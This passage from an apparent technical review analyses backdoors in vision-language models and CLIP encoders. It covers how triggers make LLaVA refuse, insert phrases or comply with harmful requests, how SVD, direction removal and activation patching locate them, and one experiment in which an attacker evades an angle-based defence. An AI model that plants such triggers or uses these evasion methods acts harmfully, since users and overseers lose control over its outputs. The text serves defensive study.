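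A trigger can also be decodable without the model using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in tests with synthetic data that probes recovered a property with high accuracy even though the task didn't require it.

### Taking a weight change apart

Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between one of the adapter's matrices after and before tuning. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any such matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

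$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the input, each $u_i$ is a direction in the output, and both have length 1. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the piece. The pieces come in order of strength, and the input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. A matrix that needs only one piece has rank one, for example

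$$\begin{pmatrix}2.4&3.2\\1.8&2.4\end{pmatrix}=5\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix maps (1, 0) to (2.4, 1.8) and (0, 1) to (3.2, 2.4). Both outputs point in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The input (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), gives zero. A rank-one change therefore responds to a single feature of the input and changes the output along a single direction. If a backdoor worked this way, that feature would indicate the trigger and the output direction would lead to the attacker's text.

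A piece's share of the whole change is its squared strength divided by the sum of all squared strengths. If the matrix above had a second piece of strength 1, the first would account for 25/26 of the total, or 96%.

The changes in the poisoned adapters are much less concentrated. In the second matrix, the strongest piece accounts for about 20% of the change in three of the backdoors and just under 50% in the backdoor for harmful requests. The researchers call this diffuse compared with a single dominant direction. However, the second matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so if all its pieces were equally strong, each would account for only about 0.02%.

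Whether 20% is unusual depends on what clean tuning produces. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned LoRA updates in text-only models were more concentrated than benign ones. A classifier that used concentration and other statistics separated 50 benign from 50 poisoned updates without error in each of three language models. LLaVA's adapter doesn't seem to follow this pattern. Yang and colleagues compared six backdoored adapters with a clean fine-tuned control and found nearly identical singular values, so fine-tuning this adapter produces a diffuse change with or without a backdoor.

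### Looking for trigger neurons

For the refusal backdoor, *ProjLens* measured how strongly and how often each of the adapter's 4,096 hidden neurons was active on clean and on triggered images. The two distributions were almost the same, and *ProjLens* concludes that the backdoor has no dedicated neurons.

Such a comparison can miss a small group of neurons. A dozen dedicated neurons would make up 0.3% of the total and hardly show in the distribution. If some neurons became more active and equally many became less active, the distribution might not change at all. Comparing each neuron with itself would avoid both problems.

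The result also comes from noise that covers the whole image, and patches may work differently. As one of their comparison methods, Yang and colleagues applied the pruning test of Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg to LLaVA's adapter, then trained the adapter on clean data. On COCO, this reduced a patch backdoor's ASR to 0.6%, while the same training without pruning left it at 98.4%. Pruning barely helped when the trigger was a blended picture, where the ASR was 86.9% with pruning and 93.2% without it. Results with pruning were similar on VQAv2, at 4.5% for the patch and 97.9% for the blended picture. Some patch backdoors therefore seem to depend on neurons that ordinary images barely activate, which supports the spare-capacity claim of Shen and colleagues better than their heat maps do.

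### Removing the strongest pieces

A more direct test of where a backdoor is stored is to delete part of the change. *ProjLens* subtracts the $k$ strongest pieces from one matrix of the poisoned adapter and leaves the other matrix alone:

$$W'=W_{\text{poisoned}}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The table shows the effect on accuracy for the refusal backdoor, on CIDEr (multiplied by 100, as elsewhere) for the two captioning backdoors, and on the share of harmless answers for the last backdoor. The first three columns of numbers presumably cover triggered images, because the poisoned models score much higher on clean ones.

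| Backdoor | Nothing removed | One piece removed from first matrix | One piece removed from second matrix | Clean images, poisoned model | Clean images, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (accuracy) | 6.0% | 20.8% | 65.6% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| Added phrase (CIDEr) | 37 | 37 | 33 | 92 | 24 |
| Pink elephant (CIDEr) | 18 | 24 | 39 | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful requests (harmless answers) | 28.9% | 86.9% | 37.9% | 99.2% | 25.0% |

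For the refusal backdoor, removing a single piece from the second matrix restores accuracy to almost its level on clean images. After this removal, the model gave harmless answers to 86.9% of harmful requests, compared with only 25% for the original model. If the removal had merely undone the tuning, the rate of harmless answers should have stayed low. The edit evidently removed much of the backdoor and kept what the model had learned from the clean examples.

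Removing pieces hardly helps with the added phrase. CIDEr never exceeds 42, even with five removed. The score is also hard to interpret here, because undoing the tuning altogether would lower it towards the original model's 24, with or without the phrase. The researchers don't report how often the phrase still appeared. The pink elephant is an intermediate case, with CIDEr reaching at most 42.

The strongest pieces may hold whatever tuning changed most. The phrase model's score on clean captions rose from 24 to 92, so it had a lot to learn about the style of Flickr30k captions, and its strongest pieces may mainly hold that style. The type of trigger might also matter, since removal worked for the two triggers that cover the whole image but worked much less well for the patch and the icon.

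The reverse experiment adds pieces of the change to the original adapter. Adding only the strongest piece never produced a refusal, while adding the three strongest pieces of both matrices gave an attack success rate of 75.4%. So one piece can be necessary for the refusal backdoor but not enough to create it.

None of this shows whether poisoning overwrote the image features or added something to them. The frozen encoder still supplies the original features, so repairing the weights would restore the image content in either case.

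### A common direction in the visual tokens

To see what the weight changes do to images, *ProjLens* compares the visual tokens that the adapter produces before and after tuning. For one image, the differences form a table $\Delta E$ with 576 rows, one for each token, and 4,096 columns. SVD works on this table too. If its strongest piece has strength $s$, token weights $a$ and direction $d$, then token $j$ moves by approximately

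$$\Delta e_j\approx s\,a_j\,d$$

All tokens of an image move in the same direction $d$, and the weight $a_j$ determines how far each one moves.

The researchers calculated $d$ separately for each image and compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 100% for identical directions and 0% for unrelated ones. For the added phrase, the similarity was 99.81% among clean images, among triggered images, and between the two groups. For the refusal, the three values were between 91% and 95%. The token weights $a$ varied much more, with similarities of 33% to 46%.

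They then compared the refusal backdoor's direction with the vector of every word in the language model's vocabulary, as the logit lens does for hidden states. "Given" and "nor" often ranked first, and "I" and "m" ranked near the top in about a third of cases. The match with the refusal is partial, since it begins with "I'm sorry" and contains "given" but not "nor". Still, "I" and "m" would be odd results if the model had learned only to give short answers to questions about photographs. The researchers show this analysis only for the refusal backdoor.

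These results fit an additive shift better than pure overwriting of features or pure redirection of attention. However, a shift that is the same for clean and triggered images can't by itself determine when the model refuses.

A readable common shift can also appear without a backdoor. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models fine-tuned on material such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers measured how tuning changed the models' internal vectors on the first few words of unrelated web text, then averaged the differences. The average often decoded to words related to the training data, such as "culinary" for the baking model, and adding it to the model's vectors made the model write about that topic. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect.

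In *ProjLens*'s refusal experiment, about one training example in eleven ended in the same sentence, so training may have shifted the model's response to every image somewhat toward that sentence. Training with many unrelated examples would show whether the backdoor can work without this common shift. If it can, the shift would be a side effect of narrow training.

### A raised probability without refusals

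The researchers see further evidence of the common shift in how the models treat clean images. They measure how readily a model produces the attacker's text with

$$P=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ when all the tokens before it are already in place. The last column applies the same measure to the normal answer.

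| Backdoor | Attacker's text, clean images, before tuning | Attacker's text, clean images, after tuning | Attacker's text, triggered images, after tuning | Normal answer, clean images, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 13.3% | 50.9% | 97.1% | 64.2% |
| Added phrase | 0.6% | 4.7% | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| Pink elephant | 4.6% | 9.1% | 97.2% | 25.1% |
| Harmful requests | 17.4% | 72.4% | 96.6% | 76.3% |

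On clean images, the value for the refusal rises from 13.3% to 50.9%, but the model still answers normally. *ProjLens* interprets this as a hidden bias towards the attacker's output. The values for the refusal and the normal answer add up to 115%, so they can't be the probabilities of two competing answers, and 50.9% doesn't mean that the model is close to refusing half the time.

The measure is an average per token (a geometric mean), and one very unlikely token hardly affects it. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens. The first has a probability of one in a million, and the other 19 are certain once the sentence has begun. Then

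$$P=(10^{-6})^{1/20}=10^{-0.3}\approx 0.50$$

A model could therefore score 50% and almost never refuse. Tuning may have made the adapter better at helping the model continue a refusal once it has started, without making the model more likely to start one.

With the backdoor for harmful requests, the measure and the model's behaviour moved in opposite directions. On clean images, the measure's value for complying rose from 17.4% to 72.4%, even though the share of harmless answers rose from 25% to 99%. The probability of the first token would be a better measure of a hidden bias, especially when compared with the same probability in a model fine-tuned on clean data.

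### Why tokens with longer features move further

The researchers propose that the length, or norm, of the encoder's feature vectors distinguishes triggered images from clean ones, since the common direction alone does not. Within an image, the token weights $a_j$ correlate with these lengths at more than 0.95. The researchers suggest that a trigger changes the length of some vectors, that the adapter then pushes those tokens further in the common direction, and that this larger push activates the backdoor.

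The correlation is much weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any change to an adapter would produce it. Suppose the adapter were a single matrix, as in the first LLaVA, and tuning changed it by $\Delta W$. Let $h_j$ be the encoder's vector for patch $j$, with length $n_j$ and direction $\hat h_j$. The token's movement along $d$ is then

$$d\cdot(\Delta W h_j)=n_j\,\big(d\cdot\Delta W\hat h_j\big)$$

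The expression in brackets doesn't depend on the vector's length. If the vectors in an image share a large component, the expression will be similar for all of them, and the movement will be nearly proportional to $n_j$ even without a trigger or an attacker.

LLaVA-1.5's adapter has a GELU between its two matrices, but for large inputs GELU behaves much like ReLU, whose output doubles when its input doubles. Ignoring the offsets, doubling the length of a feature vector therefore roughly doubles the outputs of the old and new adapters, and so the difference between them. Researchers could check this by adding a random matrix of the same size to the original adapter and recalculating the correlation.

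A few extreme tokens, such as the background tokens with very long feature vectors in some vision encoders, could also raise the correlation. Suppose six of the 576 tokens have features ten times as long as the others and move ten times as far. Suppose also that length and movement each vary by 20% (one standard deviation) among the other 570 tokens but are unrelated. The correlation for the whole image would still be about 0.95. Recomputing it without the longest tokens would show whether the relationship holds for the rest.

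The proposed mechanism depends on triggers changing the lengths of the feature vectors, but *ProjLens* doesn't measure this. It shows maps of the token weights for three images with and without a trigger. A proper test would compare vector lengths across many such pairs. It would also need to show why clean images that happen to contain long vectors don't set off the backdoor.

The similarity figures for the added phrase count against a strong effect. Its green patch is always in the same place, so a much larger shift at that position should make the token weights of triggered images more alike. If the patch accounted for a tenth of the squared token weights in every triggered image, and the rest stayed as similar as in clean images, the similarity would rise from 35% to

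$$0.1+0.9\times 0.35=0.415$$

The measured values are 35.04% for clean images and 35.24% for triggered ones. Any extra shift at the patch must therefore be a very small part of the total. It could still matter, because a single token can affect the language model's output, but the hypothesis suggests a larger difference.

Researchers could test whether length matters by rescaling feature vectors without changing their directions. In a clean image, they could stretch the vectors at one position to the length they have when the patch is there. In a triggered image, they could shrink the vectors to their normal length. If the hypothesis is right, stretching should set off the backdoor and shrinking should stop it.

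### Comparing with a clean fine-tuned adapter

*ProjLens* has no clean fine-tuned control, so the differences it reports also include the effects of ordinary task learning. Yang and colleagues included this control for the same adapter. They subtracted the original weights from those of a backdoored adapter and a clean fine-tuned one, then compared the strongest input directions of the two changes.

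They used principal angles, which describe how two sets of directions lie relative to each other. Two planes through the same point in a room, for instance, share a line, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is the tilt between them. When they compared the five strongest directions of each change, most angles were below 30°, but one was above 70° in all six attacks. The backdoored adapter had learned mostly the same things as the clean one, plus a response to some feature that the clean one largely ignored.

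In the main experiments, they compared ten directions from each matrix and removed those at an angle of more than 50° to the clean set. They also removed an equal number of directions that the two adapters shared most closely, or of directions chosen at random from the ten. These are the success rates on COCO:

| Attack | No removal | Directions foreign to clean tuning removed | Most closely shared directions removed | Random directions removed (average of five runs) |
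|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch) | 99.4% | 0% | 83.8% | 70.7% |
| Blended picture | 97.9% | 0% | 72.1% | 58.5% |
| WaNet (warping) | 98.6% | 0% | 0% | 60.2% |
| ISSBA (hidden text) | 98.4% | 0% | 0% | 36.9% |
| TrojVLM (patch) | 100% | 0% | 93.4% | 60.0% |
| VLOOD (patch) | 81.6% | 0% | 4.5% | 42.7% |

The foreign directions made up only 3% to 15% of the squared change in the weights, and the shared directions 10% to 26%. For the patch, blended-picture and TrojVLM attacks, removing the foreign directions stopped the backdoor, but removing the shared ones didn't. This is good evidence that these three backdoors depend on particular directions. For the other three attacks, removing the shared directions also stopped or nearly stopped the backdoor, so its location is less specific. In all six attacks, clean captions were worse after removing the shared directions than after removing the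 foreign ones.

These results make it doubtful that the largest common change is the backdoor. The directions that mattered for stopping an attack were often not the strongest ones. When Yang and colleagues compared only the three strongest, several attacks kept a high success rate, and the researchers had to compare about ten to stop every attack they tested.

This may also explain why removing the strongest pieces hardly helped against the added phrase in *ProjLens*. TrojVLM and VLOOD also insert a phrase, and both stopped working once the researchers chose the directions by comparing with clean tuning. The attack on the same TrojVLM model had still succeeded 50.0% of the time under PurMM and 11.7% under CleanSight.

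Yang and colleagues call the foreign directions "hijacked" because the total strength of the weight update stays the same, but part of it now serves the attacker. The term doesn't mean that the adapter has lost features it had before tuning.

A foreign direction isn't proof of a backdoor either. When the researchers applied their procedure to models without a backdoor, it found directions to remove in every case. Removing them raised LLaVA's caption score from 125.2 to 133.1 and lowered its VQAv2 score from 71.0 to 66.9. The reference model in these tests had only a few steps of clean training, so some differences were to be expected. The paper doesn't give the angles between two fully trained clean models, which would show how much ordinary runs differ.

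The backdoor can work without a direction nearly perpendicular to the clean ones. In one experiment, the attacker's training penalised any change outside the clean directions. Attack success rates then stayed above 91% under the defence's usual cut-off of 50°, though a cut-off of 20° still reduced them to 0%. With a slightly stronger penalty, the success rate fell from 93.8% to 5.5% even without a defence, so the backdoor couldn't work entirely within the clean directions.

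The backdoor had a low success rate when the researchers kept only the foreign directions and discarded the rest of the change. It needs these directions, but they aren't enough to run it, as with the attempt to rebuild the refusal from one piece. If the backdoor were a self-contained signal that the adapter simply adds to the visual tokens, it should have survived better. The researchers suggest that it also relies on the surrounding changes from ordinary learning.

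### Testing the shift itself

An added shift can control a model. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that a malicious provider builds into a model's code without poisoned training. When a trigger word appears, the model adds a fixed vector to one of its internal representations, which pushes the output towards the attacker's goal. Without the trigger, the addition is exactly zero.

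A poisoned adapter has no such switch. Its common shift is present in every image, so the part that matters is whatever the trigger adds to it. Let $H$ be the encoder's output for a clean image and $H'$ its output for the same image with the trigger. Let $f_p$ be the poisoned adapter and $f_c$ a clean fine-tuned one. The change that belongs to both the poisoning and the trigger is

$$D=\big[f_p(H')-f_c(H')\big]-\big[f_p(H)-f_c(H)\big]$$

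Anything poisoning does equally to both images cancels out of $D$, as does the trigger's effect on a normal adapter. *ProjLens*'s account could be right if $D$ points in the common direction $d$, but if $D$ points elsewhere, the analysis of the strongest piece has missed the backdoor.

Neither *ProjLens* nor Yang and colleagues changed the visual tokens directly. Subtracting $D$ from the tokens of triggered images should restore normal answers, and adding it to the tokens of clean images should produce the attacker's text. Researchers could repeat both steps using only the part of $D$ along $d$, and again using only the remainder. If the part along $d$ has no effect and the remainder does, the common direction is a trace of the training data, and the backdoor works through something more specific to the trigger.

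## Poisoned image encoders taken apart by component

A frozen encoder still supplies the original features of every image, so any loss of content in the adapter experiments has to happen later. If the attacker trains the encoder itself, the features it supplies could already be missing part of the original image. Most research on poisoned encoders concerns CLIP, the image network in LLaVA. Many larger systems are built on CLIP, and *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a trigger planted in it can persist through later tasks.

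### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors with the same number of entries. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

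To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "An image of a dog", and picks the class whose text is most similar to the image. A backdoor moves images that contain a trigger towards a concept the attacker chose. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that small triggers can cause disproportionately large shifts because CLIP's predictions depend only on these similarities.

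### An image representation as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked out how much each part of the encoder contributes to the result. Besides the patches, the encoder processes an extra vector called the class token, and a matrix $P$ converts its final state into the image representation. Every layer adds its results to what is already there, so the representation is a sum:

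$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P z_0+\sum_{l} P a^{l}+\sum_{l} P m^{l}$$

Here $z_0$ is the class token at the start, $a^l$ is what attention in layer $l$ adds to it, and $m^l$ is what that layer's MLP adds. (The formula leaves out the normalisation of vectors, which Gandelsman and colleagues treat separately.) The attention part splits further into heads $h$ and patches $i$:

$$a^{l}=\sum_h\sum_i \alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

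The attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that the class token gives to patch $i$. The vector $z_i^{l-1}$ represents that patch in the layer below, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ determines what the head passes on. The sum also includes a term from the class token itself.

For example, an encoder could have two heads, one MLP and two patches. The first number in each vector counts towards the text "dog" and the second towards "boat".

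| | Patch with the dog | Patch in the corner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.6, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.7, 0) |
| Head B | (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| MLP | – | – | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Image representation | | | (1.0, 0.3) |

The cosine similarity is 0.96 with "dog" and 0.29 with "boat". A trigger in the corner then changes head B's contribution from that patch to (0, 1.3). The representation becomes (1.0, 1.5), with similarities of 0.55 and 0.83. CLIP therefore classifies the image as "boat". The similarity with "dog" has dropped by more than 40%, although none of the contributions towards "dog" have changed.

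A representation of (0.2, 0.3) would give the same two similarities, even though four fifths of the dog content would be gone. CLIP's scores therefore can't distinguish an addition from a replacement here, but the contributions of individual components can.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which components matter in a normal CLIP by replacing the components' contributions with averages over many images. Doing this for all MLPs at once lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points in three versions of the network. Replacing all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those four reduced accuracy drastically.

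Many heads in these late layers have a recognisable speciality. In one version, a head in the second-to-last layer responds mainly to colours, and others respond to animals, shapes or locations. Knowing these specialities can help improve accuracy. On a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds give a misleading clue to the species, removing the heads associated with that clue raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 48% to 73%.

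The method measures only direct contributions to the representation. If an early layer detects a pattern and a late head uses that information to write to the representation, the method attributes the contribution only to the head.

### Patch triggers in the heads, global triggers in the MLPs

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of decomposition to triggered images. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, mostly in the last layer. Triggers that alter the whole image mainly affected MLPs across several late layers. Some heads in the last layer were unaffected, and some kept their original specialities, such as colour or location.

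The difference between the two types of trigger fits how the components work. A patch trigger is in one place, and only attention can carry information about it to the class token. A global trigger leaves traces in every image patch, so the class token will probably have collected some of them long before the last layers. An MLP can then amplify the signal without more information from the image.

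The result for global triggers is also the closest parallel in CLIP to the idea of spare capacity. If the MLPs contribute almost nothing directly to normal classification, a backdoor can add a shift through their direct path to the output without displacing what the heads contribute. But this comparison combines two studies, and the MLPs' small direct effect doesn't make them idle, since later attention layers also use their output.

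It would be easy to read the result for patch triggers as evidence of redirected attention, but a head's contribution can change in two ways. Let $\alpha_i$ be its attention weights and $v_i=W_{VO}z_i$ the content it takes from each patch in a clean fine-tuned control, and let $\alpha'_i$ and $v'_i$ be the same quantities in the poisoned encoder for the same triggered image. The difference between the two contributions is

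$$\sum_i\alpha'_i v'_i-\sum_i\alpha_i v_i=\sum_i(\alpha'_i-\alpha_i)\,v_i+\sum_i\alpha'_i\,(v'_i-v_i)$$

The first sum on the right is the effect of redirected attention, and the second is the effect of changed content. Reporting the two sums separately for each affected head would help show whether the backdoor redirects attention or overwrites features.

Poisoning may not have changed the last layer's weights, even though the backdoor's effects are concentrated there. It could instead train a middle layer to mark triggered patches. The last-layer heads would then respond to the mark, and the decomposition would show them as affected. Researchers could check this by replacing the poisoned encoder's last layer with the control's. If the backdoor still worked, its source would be in an earlier layer.

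The surviving heads are good evidence against complete overwriting, because a head that still responds to colour in triggered images preserves information about the original picture. That information may not be what a user needs, though. For a photo of a brown dog on grass, the representation can retain the colour and the grass but not the dog.

He et al. also used their findings to build defences that run while the model is in use, and report that they are effective. These defences detect affected heads and repair their contributions, or reject images in which too many heads are affected. Whether a successful repair shows that the image's content survived the backdoor depends on what replaces the affected contributions. If the replacement is an average over many images, it contains nothing specific to the image being processed, so a correct answer must come from content that the backdoor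 left intact in other components. If the replacement comes from a clean encoder's processing of the same image, it would restore the content from outside the poisoned encoder.

### When a head's description changes

Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C2 Attack*, looked at individual heads in more detail. They fine-tuned two CLIP-based classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. One was trained on clean data and the other on data with a small patch of black and white pixels as the trigger. They then listed five concepts for each head, once with the trigger in the images and once without, using TEXTSPAN, the algorithm Gandelsman and colleagues had used to describe what heads specialise in. The table counts how many concepts the two lists share.

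| Head | Clean fine-tuned model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 15 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A head in layer 22 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Layer 23, head 1 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Layer 23, head 6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Layer 23 is the last layer, since the numbering starts at zero. The clean model is a control that many of the LLaVA experiments lack, and it shows that the patch alone hardly changes the lists. The two heads in layer 23 also fit the finding that a patch backdoor affects only some of the last layer's heads. The change in layer 20 fits less well with a backdoor concentrated in the last layer.

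Whether the lists are evidence of overwriting depends on how TEXTSPAN makes them. For each image, it computes how well each description in a large pool matches a head's output. It selects the description whose match varies most between images, removes that description's direction from the data, and repeats. The lists therefore describe how a head's output differs between images and omit anything that is the same in every image.

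This makes the method blind to the simplest kinds of shift and redirection. Let $c_k$ be the head's output for image $k$, and $t$ the vector of a description. If the trigger adds the same vector $s$ to every image, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big[t\cdot(c_k+s)\big]=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[t\cdot c_k\big]$$

If the trigger instead draws a share $\beta$ of the head's attention in every image and always supplies the same content $s$, then

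$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big[t\cdot((1-\beta)c_k+\beta s)\big]=(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[t\cdot c_k\big]$$

All the variances shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same, and TEXTSPAN still selects the same descriptions unless $\beta$ is 1. A uniform additive shift or a uniform redirection of attention should therefore have left the lists unchanged, but in two of the four heads, none of the original descriptions remained.

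That leaves two main possibilities. The head may have lost the differences between the original images, which would be overwriting. Or the trigger's effect may vary between images, adding differences that push the old concepts out of the top five without erasing them. The head's total variance over triggered images would help distinguish these cases, because it should fall in the first and rise in the second.

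TEXTSPAN selects the best match from the pool of descriptions it is given, which here were the label names of another dataset. The lists for photographs of frogs and lorries contain entries such as "Bathrooms" and "Bedclothes". A new list therefore shows that the head's output changed, but not which features of the animal or vehicle disappeared.

Four heads are also only about 1% of the 384 in this version of CLIP. Some of the lists changed even on ordinary images without a trigger, where the clean and backdoored models share 13 of 20 concepts. Comparing several pairs of clean models trained from different random starting points would show how much of that difference is due to poisoning.

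### Why triggered images cluster

If poisoning wiped out an image's content, the encoder should represent all triggered images almost identically. Sun and colleagues found that triggered images do form a cluster, separate from genuine images of the target class. So a photograph of a dog with a trigger for "boat" doesn't simply acquire the features of a photograph of a boat.

*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* reaches a similar conclusion from the text side. In that study, ordinary images were close to both the predicted caption and other wordings of it, while triggered images matched the text only superficially. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for the meaning of "boat" and the other two for particular wordings. The target caption is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a paraphrase is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A real photograph of a boat, at (1,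 0, 0), has a similarity of 0.8 with both. A triggered image that training has pushed exactly onto the target caption has a similarity of 1 with that caption but only 0.64 with the paraphrase.

Neither result settles whether the dog is still there. Researchers often show clusters of this kind in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), and a plot can easily give the impression that the original content has vanished. The method first converts the distances between images into probabilities $p_{ij}$ that two images are neighbours, using a scale that adapts to how crowded each region is. It then arranges points on a plane so that the corresponding probabilities $q_{ij}$ come as close as possible to the originals, by minimising

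$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This heavily penalises separating close neighbours but hardly constrains how far apart distant groups end up. A tight group in the plot may be spread out in the original space, and a wide gap between two groups doesn't measure how far the trigger moved the images.

A plot can also hide content that is perfectly recoverable from the representation. Suppose the first number of a representation is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the second is the strength of the trigger signal, which varies between images. Two triggered cats are at (0, 20) and (0, 24), and a triggered dog is at (1, 20.3). The first cat is 4 away from the other cat but about 1.04 from the dog. If many images vary like this, cats and dogs will mix in the plot because the trigger signal determines which images are neighbours. A probe that reads only the first number would still tell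 them apart every time.

If triggered cats and dogs formed separate groups within the trigger's cluster, their original content would clearly have survived. Mixed groups, however, are only weak evidence that the content is gone. Showing that it was lost requires probing for the original class in the full-dimensional space and comparing accuracy on the same triggered images between the poisoned encoder and a clean fine-tuned control.

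Measurements in the full representation space can also correct the impression that poisoned examples form a dense cluster. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoned training examples have unusually sparse surroundings in CLIP's representation space. Standard outlier detectors, which compare the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, found them easily. The detectors also revealed an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned images, that had been trained into a popular released model.

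Poisoned images can form a cluster and still have sparse surroundings. If only 10 of 10,000 images contain the trigger, at least 11 of a poisoned image's 20 nearest neighbours must be ordinary images, which may be far away. The same region looks dense in a plot where half of the images have a trigger. The number of triggered images included therefore partly determines how tightly those images appear to cluster.

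### Poisoned encoders compared with poisoned adapters

Training puts more pressure on an encoder to discard image content than on an adapter whose target is a caption with an extra phrase. In the dog example, the representation (1.0, 1.5) reaches a similarity of only 0.83 with "boat" because it still contains the dog. Training can raise this to 0.99 by either removing most of the dog content or increasing the second number to about 7. Either works equally well because CLIP compares only the directions of representations. The poisoned captions in *TrojVLM* still had to describe the picture, so the adapter needed to keep its content. An adapter trained to produce a fixed refusal has no such need, so the output the attacker wants matters as well as which part the attacker trains.

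The backdoor may still be a separable addition to the encoder's weights. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) estimated the backdoor's part of the weights in CLIP models and subtracted it. When they knew the trigger, this removed about 99% of the backdoor and kept 96% of the accuracy on clean images, so poisoning had evidently not destroyed the network's ability to represent ordinary images. But the added weights could still erase an image's content whenever the trigger is present, so additive weights are compatible with overwritten features, as they are in the adapter.

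The evidence for replaced content is therefore somewhat stronger in poisoned encoders than in poisoned adapters, mainly because some heads' concepts changed completely. But it varies by trigger. With a patch trigger, some heads change and others keep their specialities. With a global trigger, much of the change appears in MLPs, so the heads' contributions may stay largely intact. An explanation that fits one trigger in one trained component may not fit others. Zhang and colleagues also found that spatial changes to the picture worked better against a poisoned CLIP than against LLaVA, which suggests that backdoors in the two models can depend on different signals.

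It is unclear how much of this carries over to LLaVA, which uses the patch vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer, without the class token, rather than CLIP's final image representation. A backdoor located entirely in the last layer's heads would never reach LLaVA's adapter. When *BackdoorVLM* planted backdoors by tuning only LLaVA's encoder, the backdoors had to form in earlier layers, because the last layer, whose output LLaVA doesn't use, receives no training signal. Content that a backdoor overwrites in CLIP's final representation may still be present in the vectors that LLaVA receives.

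Researchers could test this directly by freezing a poisoned encoder, training a new adapter on triggered images with their normal captions, and doing the same with a clean fine-tuned encoder. If the two encoders led to equally good generated captions, the poisoned one would have kept the images' content, however strongly it clusters them by trigger. Clearly worse captions from the poisoned encoder would mean that content was missing or much harder to recover.

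## Triggers that reuse the language model's existing circuits

When an attacker trains only the adapter, the visual tokens can only activate language model components that existed before the poisoning. For example, a backdoor that makes the model refuse could activate the components that produce ordinary refusals. If the attacker also trains the language model, the backdoor could reuse existing components or rely on new ones. The most direct evidence on reuse comes from text-only language models with a backdoor that switches their output from English to another language.

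### Copying an activation from one run to another

Researchers look for the components involved with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. It takes three runs:

1. The model processes an input with the trigger, and the researchers store its activations.
2. The model processes a matching input without a working trigger and gives its normal output.
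3. The model processes the second input again, but the researchers replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the stored one. All later steps run as usual.

If the output moves towards the attacker's, that activation contained information about the trigger that can change the output. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measure this as

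$$R=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{normal}}}{d_{\text{triggered}}-d_{\text{normal}}}\times 100\%$$

where $d$ is the average score the model gives to a set of French words minus its average score for a set of English words. Suppose $d$ is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 without it. If copying one component's activation raises $d$ from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery $R$ is 4.0/6.4, or 62.5%.

Researchers can also copy a component's activation from a run without the trigger into a run with it. If the backdoor stops working, it depended on that component's original activation in the triggered run.

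The features that rank as most influential may not be the ones that control a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a text model switch to French. It ranked features by multiplying activations by gradients, the same quantities that Grad-CAM uses. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features were among the top 20 for 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. But strengthening any one of them produced French in at most 3% of cases, and removing all three raised the rate of French answers from 71% to 77%. The features apparently took part in writing French but did not control the backdoor.

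Patching results depend on what replaces the trigger in the normal input. Kulumba and colleagues first used random noise, which made the model write garbage in 6 of 10 test cases, and then switched to common English words. When they restored the state of the last position at layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with English words. In the deeper layers they checked, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

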